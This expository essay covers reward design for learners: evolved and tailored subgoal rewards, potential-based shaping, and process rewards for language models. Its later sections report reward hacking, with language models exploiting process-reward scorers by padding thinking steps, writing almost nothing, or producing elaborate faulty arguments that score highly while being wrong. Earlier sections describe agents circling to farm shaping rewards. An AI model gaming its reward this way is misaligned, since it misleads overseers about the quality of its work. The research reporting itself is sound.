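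The optimal reward function can't do worse than rewarding the objective directly, because direct reward is one of the candidates. Without that candidate, as Sorg points out, there is no such guarantee. The guarantee also holds only on average over the chosen environments, and only for the true optimum, which a search may miss. Since it is nearly true by definition, the experiments have to show whether some other reward does strictly better, and for which learners.

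### A reward for water when only food counts

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) tested this with a program in a 6-by-6 grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Their positions differ between environments but stay fixed for the program's lifetime of 75,000 steps. Eating removes hunger for one step, and every step without hunger adds 1 to fitness. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty program can't eat, so water is only a means to food. After a drink, thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step.

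They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which gave a fixed reward to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry program is better off by 0.04 at each step when it isn't thirsty. A drink keeps thirst away for about ten steps on average, so it is worth about 0.4, not far below the 0.51 that a program usually gains from a meal.

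Every reward function that beat the best direct reward for eating also penalised thirst. Fitness depended heavily on the size of the penalty and peaked at 0.04. Some reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the program spent too little time eating.

The best direct reward also included a small penalty for every hungry step. This encourages exploration because learned values start near zero, so actions that have already brought a penalty look worse than untried ones. Programs that got a positive reward for eating and zero for everything else did very poorly. Since the best direct reward also encouraged exploration in this way, such exploration can't explain why a reward that took account of thirst did better.

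Singh and colleagues chose hunger and thirst as the features that could affect reward, and allowed only certain values for each. *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) relaxed both restrictions by using genetic programming, which repeatedly mutates and selects small computer programs, to evolve programs that calculate rewards (see also the journal article by Niekum, Barto and Spector, 2010). When these programs could use only hunger and thirst, the evolved reward beat the best one from the earlier search. It did slightly better still when they could also use the learner's position. Adding up to four meaningless random variables slowed progress relatively little. These results make the parallel with evolution more convincing, because natural selection isn't limited to a short list of features chosen in advance.

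### Learning to open boxes before they contain food

In an experiment from the 2010 paper by Singh and colleagues, the useful behaviour was even further from the benefit it produced. The grid now has two boxes, in corners that vary between environments. When the program opens a box, it has one step to eat any food inside before the food disappears. An open box closes with probability 0.1 at each step and then contains food again. Only eating counts as fitness.

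Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. In one condition, the boxes contained food throughout a lifetime of 10,000 steps. In the other, a lifetime lasted 20,000 steps, and the boxes were empty for the first 10,000.

In the second condition, the best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having just eaten, −0.01 for being hungry while a box was half open, and −0.05 for being hungry at any other time. Opening a box therefore only reduced the penalty for being hungry, but this has much the same effect as a positive reward, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best.

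With these rewards, the program spent the first half of its life running between the boxes and opening them, and it could eat at nearly its full rate as soon as food appeared. A program with the best direct reward for eating got −0.01 at every step of the first half, whatever it did, so it could learn nothing about using the boxes until food appeared.

When food was available from the start, opening a box earned a reward of 0.1 or 0.2, while other hungry states earned between −0.01 and −0.05. This gap was larger than when the learner had to wait for food. Singh and colleagues had expected the reward for opening to be more striking when food came late. Its effect on behaviour was more striking, but the size of the best subgoal reward evidently does not depend in a simple way on how far off the payoff is.

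Singh and colleagues compare opening empty boxes to play, and suggest that evolution made play and exploration rewarding for the same reason. They cite Harry Harlow, who reported in 1950 that monkeys would work for hours at mechanical puzzles without any other reward. Hungry rats sometimes explore unfamiliar places instead of eating, and will cross an electrified grid to do so. These likings don't seem to come from learning that exploration leads to food. Children explore very soon after birth, and exploring stays appealing even when no food follows, whereas a learned reward normally fades once it stops predicting other rewards.

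### Rewards that make up for a learner's limits

A program with unlimited time could learn the value of opening boxes even if food were its only reward. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that this is true in general, and that tailored rewards help because real learners are limited. They tested the idea by varying the learners' limits.

In Sorg and colleagues' first experiment, a simulated bird lives on a grid of 3 by 3 squares with three dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer scores the bird only by how many worms it eats. The bird can see where the worm is, but it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead, and reaching a worm can require planning eight steps ahead. For each planning depth from zero to nine, Sorg and colleagues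 searched for the best combination of a reward for eating and a reward for actions that the bird had not taken recently in the same place.

At depth zero, the bird moves at random whatever its rewards are, so no reward helped. At depth eight or more, it can plan a route to any worm, and no reward did better than one for worms alone. At the depths in between, the extra reward helped greatly, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

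The result at depth eight matches Samuelson and Swinkels' benchmark, in which someone who understands enough needs no likings beyond the final goal. The economists' models leave out the case at depth zero, where a liking is also useless because the creature is too limited to act on it. Likings therefore help most at some intermediate level of understanding.

In the second experiment, the bird can plan as far ahead as it needs to, but it can't see a worm until it reaches it, and it doesn't keep track of where it has already looked. The results, averaged over 200 runs of 200,000 steps, were:

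| Bird | Worms per step | Average steps per worm |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 116,000 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 | 167 |
| Limited, with the best tailored reward | 0.0745 | 13 |
| Keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | 9 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. Singh and colleagues, who describe the same set-up, explain that the first bird's model of the world keeps predicting food where it has found some before. Suppose it finds its first worm in the top corridor. The next worm is in one of the other two and stays there until the bird eats it, so the top corridor is empty until then. Each time the bird goes back and finds nothing, its estimate of the chance of a worm there falls, to a half, a third, a quarter and so on, but never to zero. It has never found a worm anywhere else, so it keeps returning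 to the top corridor.

The best tailored reward gives a weight of 0.147 to eating and 0.989 to 1 − 1/*c*, where *c* is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action earns about 0.49 after two steps and about 0.94 after 20. The bird therefore keeps moving through the corridors and eats the worms it comes across. Its predictions are as wrong as before, just as a liking for food doesn't correct the mistaken beliefs of Samuelson and Swinkels' forager. But it now gets worms at about 65% of the rate of the bird that keeps track of where it has looked.

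This reward has to change the bird's behaviour permanently. Potential-based shaping, which designers often prefer, would not have been enough because it adds subgoal rewards without changing which behaviour is best.

The best reward for a limited learner can even reverse the designer's preferences. In an example from Sorg's dissertation, a program can eat worms on the spot, which the designer values at 0.04 each, or carry them one at a time to another corner and exchange each for a fish, which she values at 1. Learning to fish takes about 12,000 steps. Sorg searched for the best reward function for lifetimes of different lengths:

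- For lifetimes of up to about 12,000 steps, it gave a small reward for worms and none for fish.
- Between about 12,000 and 25,000 steps, it strongly rewarded eating worms and penalised eating fish, because the program had time to learn to fish but not to profit from it.
- From 26,000 steps, it rewarded fish and penalised eating worms, which kept the program from eating its bait.

Programs that used the designer's own values took up fishing only when their lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. Fish were always worth 25 times as much as worms to the designer, yet it was sometimes best for a program to dislike fish. How much a program should like a good therefore does not simply reflect the good's value.

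### What the reward holds and what the learner finds out

These experiments contain one search inside another. The outer search compares reward functions over many lifetimes, and the inner one is the learning within each lifetime. Singh and colleagues propose that the best reward captures what all the environments share, while learned values capture what is particular to one of them. Water helps a program eat in every version of the first grid, so the reward function includes it. The water's position varies, so each program has to learn it. Robson and Robalino's foraging model divides the task in the same way.

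Sorg and colleagues also tested whether such rewards carry over to a new environment. They used two worlds that the bird's model could not represent correctly. One had a dark room in which the bird couldn't tell two squares apart, and the other had a fan that blew the bird away from the worm. In both worlds the best reward penalised the bird for going where its model made poor predictions. The reward tuned to the dark room worked nearly as well in the windy world as the one tuned to the wind, bringing 0.0782 worms per step compared with 0.0806. A reward for worms alone brought 0.0335.

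Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels on the value of placing utility on eating and sex, and Sorg calls his account the "computational analog" of their idea. The parallel is closest for the worm-hunting bird, which has a faulty model that no amount of experience corrects. The program with the boxes hasn't had the experience it needs, so it is more like a mother who has too few children to learn from.

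These experiments match biology only in part. Eating stood in for reproduction, so food was the final goal, and only water and the boxes were subgoals, as food and sex are in nature. Singh and colleagues say they could equally have counted births, but they didn't run that version.

The searches were also much more thorough than natural selection. Testing 54,000 reward functions over 200 lifetimes each takes nearly 11 million lifetimes, before counting the different learning rates Singh and colleagues tried. Their search could also test any reward function on its list, whereas selection has to build on small changes to what already exists. The experiments show that likings for intermediate goods would raise the fitness of limited learners, but not that selection would find the best ones. Niekum's evolved rewards partly address this, though there too the experimenter scored each candidate.

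The simulation in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025) is closer to nature because births and deaths take the place of an experimenter's ranking of reward functions. Its animals inherit the weights that turn food, actions and sensations into reward, and during their lives they learn how to behave. They die if they run out of energy.

### Rewards written by language models

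The early experiments used tiny grids and reward functions with only a few numbers. By 2025 and 2026, researchers were using language models to design rewards for robots and other language models, on tasks where a learner rewarded only for final success learns very little.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) starts from a definition of the problem that Sorg and his colleagues published in 2010. In its system, a language model writes the code for several reward functions, and a controller trains with each in simulation. The language model then uses the scores, training curves and error messages to write the next batch.

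Li and colleagues tested the system on ten tasks for a pair of robot hands, such as stacking blocks and closing a door. Controllers rewarded only for success succeeded 1.4% of the time on average. With the best rewards the system found, they succeeded 91.8% of the time. Choosing the best of up to 128 candidates for each task must inflate the second figure a little, but it can't explain a gap this large. Five other automated methods, which also used language models, averaged between 64% and 79%.

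The choice of search method made almost no difference in controlling traffic lights, where the learner gets feedback about delays at every step. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design*, found a similar contrast in training language models. They used one small model to propose formulas for combining a few ready-made signals into a reward. For household tasks in a text-based simulation, the signals were final success and the quality of the steps in the first, middle and last third of an attempt. For mathematics, they included the answer's correctness and format. A second model trained with each formula, and the first model's reward depended on how well the second then did on tasks set aside for the purpose.

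The table shows success rates on two types of household task that were absent from training and on a standard set of mathematics problems.

| Reward used in training | Unfamiliar household tasks | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 29.7% | 59.1% |
| Plain average of all the signals | 30.5% | 54.9% |
| One formula found by the search | 65.0% | 60.5% |
| A new formula for each stage of training | 76.4% | 60.9% |

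Averaging the signals hardly helped with the household tasks and worsened performance in mathematics, where Cheng and colleagues think it improved the model's formatting at the expense of its reasoning. As with the penalty for thirst, the benefit depended on getting the amounts right. The search could also cope with a misleading signal. When they reversed one so that it penalised correct formatting, the first model learned to give it a negative weight.

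The gains in mathematics were small because a reward for the right answer already guided learning reliably. This fits the earlier result that tailored rewards did not help a bird that could plan all the way to the worm, since the reward for the final goal was enough.

Two other papers extend the same approach. In *EvoNav*, Zhao, Hua and colleagues (2026) report that robots learned to navigate better with reward functions evolved using a language model than with manually designed ones. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) again uses an inner loop to train a language model on individual tasks and an outer loop to adjust the reward across tasks.

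The main drawback is the time required, since every candidate reward needs a full training run. Li and colleagues put this at hours per candidate for robots and similar systems, and hundreds of hours for a whole search. They also had almost no success when they used a language model without reasoning training to write the rewards. Their system receives only scores, training curves and error messages, so it can't detect when a robot has got a high score by moving unnaturally.

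## When do subgoal rewards mislead a learner?

Singh and colleagues found the best rewards for a program with simulated hunger and thirst by testing thousands of candidates and scoring each by how much the program ate. Designers who have to guess at a subgoal reward can easily make learning worse, because the learner may collect the reward repeatedly and never go on to the goal.

### Riding in circles

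Suppose a learner's discount factor is 0.9, so a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. It gets 10 for reaching the goal, which ends the task, and 2 for a subgoal that it can revisit every second step. If it collects the subgoal reward now and keeps doing so for ever, the total is worth

2 + 2(0.9)² + 2(0.9)⁴ + … = 2/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 10.5.

This is more than 10, so the learner will turn back even when its next move could take it to the goal.

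A smaller subgoal reward can still mislead the learner. If the reward is worth 1, the loop is worth about 5.3. That is less than a goal within immediate reach, but more than a goal seven steps away, which is worth 10 × 0.9⁷, or about 4.8. The problem gets worse when the learner discounts future rewards less. With a discount factor of 0.99, the original loop is worth about 100, while the goal is still worth at most 10.

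In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the reward on the part of each lap that led towards the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a racing game that also went round in circles instead of finishing the race.

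### Rewards that cancel out

Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle problem to four positions in a row. Each move gives a reward of −1, except the last move, into the goal, which gives 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward gives 2 and a move back still gives −1. A round trip then gives a total of 1, so without discounting the cyclist can collect as much reward as it likes by going back and forth before entering the goal.

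The designer can fix this by subtracting the 3 whenever the cyclist moves back. A move forward then gives a net reward of 2 and a move back gives −4, so a round trip totals −2, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general form of this remedy, known as potential-based shaping. The designer attaches a number Φ, the potential, to every state. When the learner moves from state *s* to state *s′*, it receives an extra reward of

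γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the discount factor. Over a path through the states *s₀*, *s₁*, …, *sₙ*, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s₁*) − Φ(*s₀*)] + γ[γΦ(*s₂*) − Φ(*s₁*)] + … = γⁿΦ(*sₙ*) − Φ(*s₀*).

Every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the potentials are bounded, the term γⁿΦ(*sₙ*) shrinks towards zero as the path gets longer. That leaves −Φ(*s₀*), which depends only on where the learner started. Every way of behaving therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. If the task ends, the designer can get the same result by giving the final state a potential of zero.

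In the first example, the designer could give the subgoal a potential of 2 and every other state a potential of zero. Arriving at the subgoal then gives a reward of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and leaving it gives a reward of −2. The penalty for leaving comes one step later, so it is discounted to 1.8 at the time of arrival. The reward and penalty cancel, so the learner gains nothing by repeating the loop.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Any other change to the rewards, except rescaling them all, can make the wrong behaviour best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Other subgoal rewards may still be harmless in a particular environment, as a reward of 1 is for a learner close to the goal. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Porteus had already, in 1975, described transformations that preserve the best policy.

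### How a reward that cancels can still help

A reward that adds up to nothing over a whole path can still help a learner that doesn't see the whole path. Suppose again that the goal is worth 10 and γ is 0.9, and that the designer sets each state's potential to its true value, which is 9 two moves from the goal, 8.1 three moves away and 7.29 four moves away. A learner three moves away gets 0.9 × 9 − 8.1 = 0 for stepping closer and 0.9 × 7.29 − 8.1 ≈ −1.5 for stepping back. It can therefore choose correctly by looking one step ahead, before it has ever reached the goal.

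A designer who knew all the true values would hardly need a learner, but a rough estimate of them can help. In one grid world that Klassen describes, a move goes in the intended direction only about 80% of the time. The number of moves left is therefore roughly the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and the potential was minus that number.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that this kind of shaping works like setting a learner's initial value estimates. The paper compares a Q-learner that receives the extra rewards with one that receives none but starts with the potentials added to its values. Given the same experiences, both change their estimates by the same amounts, and they behave identically under almost all the usual rules for choosing actions. Experience can therefore overwrite a bad potential, though this may take a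 long time. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can make the search for a goal extremely slow.

### Why such rewards can't correct a false belief

The proof by Ng and colleagues doesn't mention beliefs, but it implies that the extra rewards don't change which plan an agent thinks best, even if her beliefs are wrong, as long as she plans far enough ahead. The extra rewards cancel along every path, including paths she only imagines, so they change every plan's expected total by the same amount, whatever probabilities she gives to the paths.

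An agent with false beliefs plans as a well-informed agent would in the world she imagines. A reward that doesn't change the best plan in any possible world therefore doesn't change the best plan in her imagined one.

Samuelson and Swinkels' forager does better if she likes food. But if an equally strong displeasure always followed the meal and she foresaw it, the displeasure would cancel the liking, and she would refuse food as often as if she had no liking for it.

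Any liking that corrects for a far-sighted agent's false beliefs can also mislead her, because it moves her away from the choice that would be best if those beliefs were true. For example, a liking of 1/3 helps the forager where going hungry gives her a 1/3 chance of success, but it would lower her overall chance of success from 0.733 to 0.628 where going hungry gives her a 0.8 chance.

A short-sighted planner, however, stops adding up shaping rewards before they cancel out. If it looks *k* steps ahead, the term γᵏΦ(*sₖ*) is left over and can influence its choice for better or worse. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025) prove in *BAMDP Shaping* that this can reduce the planner's reward by at most 2γᵏ times the largest potential over those *k* steps. With γ at 0.9 and potentials no larger than 10, the limit is about 11.8 for a planner that looks five steps ahead and 0.1 for one that looks 50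 steps ahead. So shaping has less influence, good or bad, the further ahead the planner looks.

### The value of information and the value of opportunity

Lidayan and colleagues mainly aim to explain why some added rewards help learners explore and others trap them. In their framework, the learner's state includes everything it has observed as well as its physical situation. Learning something therefore moves it to a new state, even if it stays where it is.

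They divide the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the physical situation would be worth to an ideal learner that still had only its initial beliefs. The value of information is the difference that the learner's observations make. Suppose one of two boxes contains a meal worth 10, and an animal can open only one. If the animal has no clue which box contains the meal, its situation is worth 5, which is the value of opportunity. If it has already smelled which box contains the meal, its situation is worth 10, and the extra 5 is the value of information.

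Ordinary learning programs often misestimate one part or the other. Many choose actions as if they would never learn anything more, so they undervalue information. A reward for visiting unfamiliar places can make up for this, as it did for the bird that couldn't see its worms. Programs also start with poor estimates of opportunity, because they haven't yet learned that being near a goal is good or that being near a cliff is bad. A reward for approaching the goal, or a penalty for approaching the cliff, can correct these estimates. Built-in likings make similar corrections in the economists' models.

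An added reward misleads the learner when it doesn't match either kind of value. Some designers reward a program for seeing things it failed to predict, because a failed prediction usually means the program has something to learn. But the program can never predict a television that switches channels at random, so it may watch forever without learning anything useful. Rewarding predictability instead can keep a program out of danger, but in a safe environment the program may sit in front of a blank wall.

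### What the framework guarantees

Lidayan and colleagues extend potential-based shaping by letting the potential depend on the learner's whole history of actions and observations.

When an outer process searches for good learning programs, much as evolution does, adding rewards of this form does not change which program is best. No other form guarantees this in every environment.

They tested this on a slot machine with two levers, one paying out on 10% of pulls and the other on 90%. Each program had ten pulls and didn't know which lever was which. When the potential was the number of pulls of whichever lever had paid out first, the search found good programs sooner and still reached the best strategy. When they used that number directly as a reward, the search settled on programs that stuck with the first lever to pay out, even when it was the worse one.

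The other result concerns a single learner whose potential has an upper limit and never falls during training, like the number of different levers the learner has tried. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, it adds almost the same reward whatever the learner does, so the behaviour that earns the most shaped reward is also very nearly the best by the designer's measure.

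When only one of 100 levers gave a reward, a potential of this kind led a program to try more levers, but the program still settled on the right one. A lasting reward for varied behaviour made another program keep switching between the right lever and useless ones.

A harder test used a simulated car in a valley. The engine is too weak to drive straight up to the goal, so the car has to build up speed by first backing up the opposite slope. It loses 1 point for every step until it arrives. Lidayan and colleagues tried three extra rewards:

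- A reward for being far from the bottom of the valley made the car climb higher early in training. Later it learned to avoid the goal, since arriving would have ended the supply of rewards.
- Ordinary potential-based shaping with the same distance was safe but didn't help. This may be because the car lost the extra reward each time it rolled back down.
- A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far in training helped the car reach the goal sooner, and the car did not learn to avoid it.

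The third reward works because the car gets it only for reaching a new height. The car loses nothing by rolling back, but it can't get more reward by climbing to the same height again.

These guarantees apply to learners that can eventually find the behaviour with the highest total reward. The worm-hunting bird can never find it because its model of the world is faulty. It needs a lasting reward for visiting neglected places, and the theorem doesn't cover such rewards.

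Rewards guaranteed not to distort the final behaviour may teach too little in difficult environments. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several such methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which players must explore for a long time before they score. None did better than a plain reward for exploring, which has no such guarantee and can encourage pointless risks.

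Forbes and colleagues got better results by adjusting the exploration reward only when it would change which action was best. This method can preserve the best behaviour even when the rewards don't fit the potential-based form. However, the guarantee depends on the program's estimates of how good each action is by the designer's measure, and a learner whose estimates were badly wrong would have trouble knowing when to adjust the reward.

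### Scoring the steps of an argument

Researchers who train language models to reason face the same choice between rewarding the goal and rewarding the steps. A model solving a mathematics problem writes out steps and then an answer. An outcome reward depends only on whether the answer is right. A process reward scores each step, usually with a second model called a process reward model.

Process rewards should make it easier to tell which steps led to success, but their effect depends on how they are added up. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of its estimated chance of being correct. This logarithm is never positive, so each doubtful step lowers the total. Ten steps that are each 90% likely to be correct lower it by about 1.05, while a single step that is only 50% likely lowers it by 0.69. A model that simply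 maximised the total would choose the single step.

Positive scores have the opposite effect. Suppose a model can write three good steps that score 0.9 each or ten vague ones that score 0.5 each. The vague steps earn 5 in total and the good ones only 2.7. This is the bicycle problem again, because the model earns reward for adding steps without making progress.

### Rewarding progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that the reward for a step should be the change it makes to the chance of reaching the right answer. To estimate this chance, they have a language model, called the prover, finish the solution many times from the same point.

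Suppose one step lowers the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55 and another, in a different attempt, raises it from 0.20 to 0.40. A reward for the level reached would favour the first step, 0.55 against 0.40, even though that step made success less likely. A reward for progress, meaning the change in the chance, gives the first step −0.05 and the second +0.20.

Setlur and colleagues found that when they rewarded each step by a strong prover's chance of solving the problem from there, their model learned to begin its answers by rephrasing the problem. This step was useless, but it scored well because the prover could usually solve the problem after it. A reward for the change in the chance of success would give the step almost no credit, because that chance is about the same before and after it.

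Rewards for progress also cancel, much as potentials do. If the chance of success starts at 0.3, the progress scores for a complete solution add up to 0.7 when the answer is right and −0.3 when it is wrong, however many steps the model writes. But Setlur and colleagues' training method credits each step only with its own progress, not with the later gains and losses that would cancel it, so the guarantee doesn't carry over. A prover whose ratings of steps differ greatly from the model's can mislead the model.

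The prover also has to be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose the model would succeed 10% of the time after one step and 30% after another. A prover that gets four attempts succeeds about 34% and 76% of the time, which makes the difference much clearer. A prover that gets 32 attempts succeeds about 97% and almost 100% of the time, so the difference nearly disappears. When Setlur and colleagues used provers of this type to guide a search for solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

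Adding rewards for progress during training improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone, and the model needed about a sixth of the training data to reach the same accuracy. Earlier automated process rewards had improved results by only 1% to 2%. The smaller of two provers worked best for training both a small model and a larger one.

### When the model learns to please the scorer

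Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report in *Stop Summation* that the Chinese company DeepSeek listed process rewards among the unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 paper on training reasoning models. They cite that paper and others when noting that a model can learn to exploit a score produced by another neural network. They add that process rewards take a lot of human labor or computation, because either people have to label individual steps or a computer has to complete each partial solution many times.

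Cheng, Qiao and colleagues blame much of the trouble on adding up the steps' scores. In one of their training examples, a model wrote three steps of preliminary thinking and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Adding up the scores made the model more likely to repeat the thinking steps and less likely to repeat the wrong solution steps, so it could score well by thinking about the problem without ever solving it.

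They instead judged a solution by its worst step. In the example, the solution with three good steps then scores 0.9 and the one with ten vague steps scores 0.5. With this rule, process rewards produced about the same accuracy as checking final answers, in 30% as many training steps. When they added up the step scores, training collapsed almost at once. They got their best model by also checking the final answer for a tenth of the training problems. Some models still cut their solutions to a single step or to none.

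Researchers still disagree in 2026 about how safe process rewards are. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) rates them as harder to exploit than outcome rewards and describes them as a form of potential-based shaping, with the fraction of valid steps as the potential in its example. The shaping guarantee then holds only if the model receives changes in that fraction, not the score itself, and loses the remaining credit when it finishes. Otherwise, a wrong answer with many valid steps keeps its extra reward. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) takes the more cautious view that every added reward gives a model something new to exploit.

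Recent evidence supports the cautious view, at least when nobody checks the answers. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on difficult competition problems using only process rewards. Its scores rose above 0.9 out of 1, while fewer than 4% of its answers were correct. A small model would get most of these problems wrong anyway, so the low accuracy is weaker evidence that the rewards misled it than the high scores are. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the rise in scores to changes in style.

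Judging a solution by its worst step did not solve the problem either. The model learned to write very little, so there was hardly anything to mark as wrong. When a second scorer judged solutions by their last step, the model learned to write elaborate but faulty arguments.

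## What becomes of built-in likings when the agent learns more or its world changes?

A liking that makes up for an agent's ignorance can harm her once she learns more. The harm is easy to calculate for the forager who misjudged the danger of going hungry.

### When the forager learns the truth

In Samuelson and Swinkels' example, the forager knows *p*, her chance of success if she eats. Her chance if she goes hungry is always 1/3, but she judges it by irrelevant memories. A liking of 1/3 for food raises her overall chance of success from 0.500 to 0.525.

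Suppose she learns that her chance without food is 1/3 but still likes food as much as before. She eats whenever *p* + 1/3 is greater than 1/3, so she always eats. Since *p* averages one half, her chance of success falls back to 0.500. A forager with the same knowledge but no liking for food would succeed with probability 0.556. Over 180 occasions, she used to eat wrongly 30 times and refuse wrongly 10 times. Now she never refuses wrongly, but she eats wrongly 60 times, even though she knows each time that the meal is more dangerous than hunger.

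Her liking and her new knowledge correct the same error, so together they overcorrect it. To gain from what she has learned, she also needs a weaker liking. With full knowledge and a liking *y* of no more than 1/3, her chance of success is

5/9 − *y*²/2,

so the liking has to fall below about 0.25 before she does better than she did in ignorance.

She might also learn only part of the truth. The table shows what happens as her estimate of her chance without food moves from the figure she drew from her memories towards the true one.

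| How far her estimate has moved | Success if the liking stays at 1/3 | Best liking | Success with the best liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.525 | 1/3 | 0.525 |
| A quarter of the way | 0.528 | 1/6 | 0.533 |
| Halfway | 0.525 | 1/12 | 0.545 |
| Three quarters of the way | 0.515 | 1/24 | 0.553 |
| All the way | 0.500 | 0 | 0.556 |

If an agent's built-in liking stays the same, learning a little about what raises fitness helps her slightly. By the time she is halfway to knowing the truth, she has lost that gain, and from then on she does worse the more she learns. Selection would eventually weaken the liking, but that takes many generations, and she can learn what raises fitness in one lifetime.

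Other kinds of knowledge don't have this effect. The forager's judgment of the risks of eating was already correct, so her liking for food is as useful as before when she learns that a rival is guarding it.

### When the world changes instead

A liking can also stop fitting when the world changes but the agent learns nothing new. Suppose food becomes plentiful, so the forager's chance of success without a given meal rises from 1/3 to 0.8.

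| | Chance without food is 1/3 | Chance without food is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant, no liking | 0.500 | 0.733 |
| Ignorant, liking of 1/3 | 0.525 | 0.628 |
| Informed, liking of 1/3 | 0.500 | 0.764 |
| Informed, no liking | 0.556 | 0.820 |

Learning the truth makes a forager with the liking worse off in the old world but much better off in the new one, even though her liking is now a nuisance. From her memories, she estimates her chance without food at one half on average. That used to be too optimistic, and the liking offset the mistake. Now it is too pessimistic, so her belief and her liking both push her to eat too much, and learning the truth corrects the belief. Whether better knowledge makes an old liking more harmful therefore depends on whether the liking was still correcting a mistake.

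Rayo and Robson claim that their likings lead to the best choices only in the conditions in which they evolved. Their sunlight example can show how much change such a liking can stand. The woman's liking centres on ten hours in the sun, and for each extra hour that her skin suggests, she adds only a fifth of an hour. If *d* is the difference between ten hours and the number that is now best, her average squared error is

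0.64*d*² + 0.16.

Someone who relied only on what she could see would have an average squared error of 4, so the liking helps until the best number of hours has moved by about 2.4. If the woman's descendants settle where the sun is weak and 15 hours would be best, they will choose 11 on average, and their squared error will be about 16.

More precise ancestral information produced stronger likings, and an agent with stronger likings responds less to changes she can see for herself. Likings that once suited her ancestors' environment very well may therefore be among the most harmful after a large change in her own environment.

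### Sweeteners and contraception

Refined sugar provides energy that many people no longer lack. *Frustration due to reward prediction error* suggests that sweetness must have been a sign of nutritious food for our ancestors, but is now usually a sign of added sugar. It therefore suggests that sweetness would be unpleasant today if liking tracked fitness. This conclusion is too strong for people who are short of food, but for people with plenty to eat, the case is like the right-hand column of the table, in that going without sugar has become safer while the liking for it has stayed the same.

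Artificial sweeteners taste sweet without providing the energy that sugar does, and people still enjoy the taste when they know this. Whether this is bad for a person depends on what she would have drunk otherwise. If she already eats too much and would have had a sugary drink, her enjoyment of sweetness without the energy partly offsets her overeating, though both come from outdated responses.

Animals also learn from signals from the gut, which gives them some protection against a taste that brings no energy. This is how the mice came to prefer a fatty liquid to a sweetener. But the mice were choosing between two liquids, so the result doesn't show whether sweeteners make an animal eat more or less in total. It shows even less about people, who may drink sweeteners with a meal that supplies the missing energy.

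Sex with contraception has no such check. A pregnancy takes weeks to become noticeable, and most sex didn't lead to a child even without contraception, so selection could hardly have made people lose interest in sex whenever no pregnancy followed.

People who use contraception also know what it does. *Thou Art Godshatter*, an essay on evolution and human motives, imagines creatures that care only about genetic fitness. They would have sex only to reproduce and would not bother with it while using birth control. People have much of the knowledge such creatures would need, but use it to avoid births. Contraception thus combines both causes of misfit, since people had to understand conception before they could use that knowledge to change their world. Rayo and Robson single out contraception among the modern conditions in which their mechanism may no longer be the best one.

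Contraception may not be entirely new, however. According to *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, condom-like devices are at least 5,000 years old, and many premodern peoples knew of herbal methods. This is a forum post, not a work of history, but if it is right, selection has had some time to respond. Older methods were presumably less reliable, which would have weakened the response. According to the post, humans are also on course to be the most successful species ever. Their numbers do suggest that the old likings have served reproduction well overall, though other likings might serve it better now.

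Reliable contraception should make selection favour a direct wish for children, because sexual desire alone no longer ensures that people have them. The change would be slow. If one person in ten had a strong inherited wish for children and such people left 10% more descendants than others, they would take about 23 generations, or nearly six centuries, to make up half the population.

### When is a feeling still evidence?

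People can't switch off an outdated liking, but they can decide how much to trust it. Samuelson and Swinkels reject the usual advice to follow reason whenever it conflicts with feeling. In their model, a strong urge to do something should be taken seriously because it means either that the action was very good for our ancestors or that people's information about it was usually poor.

Samuelson and Swinkels give the example of a pregnant woman who craves a particular food. She may not know why the food would be good for her, but the craving should make her think it somewhat more likely that it is, since selection has shaped her tastes to suit the needs of a fetus. The same applies to dislikes. They cite Margie Profet's 1992 work on foods that pregnant women go off and that contain toxins able to cross the placenta. They would also give some weight to unease about a business deal, because deciding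 whom to trust mattered throughout our evolution.

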